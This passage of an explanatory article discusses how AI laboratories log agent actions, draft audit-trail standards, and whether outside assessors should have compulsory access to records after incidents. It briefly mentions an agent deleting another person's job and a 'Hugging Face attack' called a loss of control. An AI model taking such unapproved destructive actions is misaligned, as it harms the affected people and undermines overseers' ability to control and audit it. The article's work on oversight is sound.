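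Authorities can also obtain records through investigations and lawsuits. The Federal Trade Commission, which has opened an inquiry into the AI laboratories, can compel companies to produce documents. California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Each side in a civil case can normally demand relevant documents from the other, so the state may eventually see records that OpenAI's assessors don't. But lawsuits come late and can't recover log entries that nobody kept.

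### Draft standards for agent logs

There is no settled standard for what a laboratory's log of an AI agent should contain. A companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists auditability and traceable identity among ten principles for managing AI agents. The report has no legal force, and it acknowledges that practice is much better developed for some of the principles than for others, with systems of several agents among the least settled areas.

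*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) is a more detailed attempt. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It requires eleven fields in every record, including the time, the agent and its version, the session, the type of action, the outcome and the hash of the previous record. The outcome can be "denied", so the log would keep blocked attempts. If an agent splits into parallel paths, each path gets its own session, and the parent session's record refers to it.

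Sharif's format would help less with Tom's deleted job. To protect privacy, the log stores only a hash of a command's parameters, so a reviewer would see that an agent called the deletion tool but not that it deleted job 8812. If she suspected that job, she could hash the same parameters and compare the results. Anyone else with the log could test every job number this way, so the hash hides little when there are few possible values. The format also doesn't require a field for the job's owner or for an ordinary approval. By Nian and colleagues' test, a laboratory that recorded only the required fields couldn't decide whether the deletion broke its rule.

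The draft has one author and expired on 29 September 2026. It aims to satisfy the Act but wrongly states that Article 12(2) requires logs to follow recognised standards, wording that comes from an early proposal and isn't in the final text. A laboratory could borrow its list of fields, but shouldn't treat compliance with the draft as evidence that its records are adequate. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have also been drafting a broader standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970.

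### Should outside access be compulsory?

At present, a laboratory chooses its assessors, negotiates what they may see and can decline to renew the agreement. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an investigation on such terms isn't truly independent. Companies with the most to hide also have the least reason to volunteer. A legal duty to give assessors access would cover those companies too, and would let assessors publish unwelcome findings without worrying about being invited back.

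Laboratories object that outsiders who read the records could leak trade secrets to competitors. The risk is real, and the information needed to judge a model's safety often overlaps with what a company most wants to protect. But the risk is a stronger argument against publishing records than against letting someone inspect them. Tax inspectors and bank supervisors routinely read confidential files under a legal duty not to disclose them.

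According to Reuters, one proposed protection would stop evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. That would make leaks less likely, but few people are qualified, so each laboratory would have fewer evaluators. Evaluators would also find it harder to notice when one company's controls are much weaker than another's.

A better objection is that each extra copy of the records adds to the risk of theft. The transcripts of the Hugging Face attack presumably contain working attack methods, and logs elsewhere may contain live credentials. Assessors can reduce this risk by reading the records on the company's premises and taking away only their notes, although they then depend on the company's equipment and search tools.

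The main reason to hesitate over giving outsiders access to Slack messages is employee privacy, because most engineers never agreed to this. Engineers may also become less candid if they expect a regulator to read everything, which is a concern with agent logs too. If access is compulsory, companies must therefore also be required to record important decisions, or they will have an incentive to keep fewer records.

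A law could start with less than full access. It could require companies to publish the detection figures GovAI has proposed, which would reveal nobody's conversations. It could also require them to preserve their records after a serious incident and open the relevant ones to an investigator they didn't choose. The case for compulsion is strongest after such an incident, because the company has the most reason to refuse and the request can be narrow. An investigator of the Hugging Face attack could have asked for every record of the ExploitGym run from 27 June, including the on-call staff's messages about the alert, without reading anyone's unrelated conversations.
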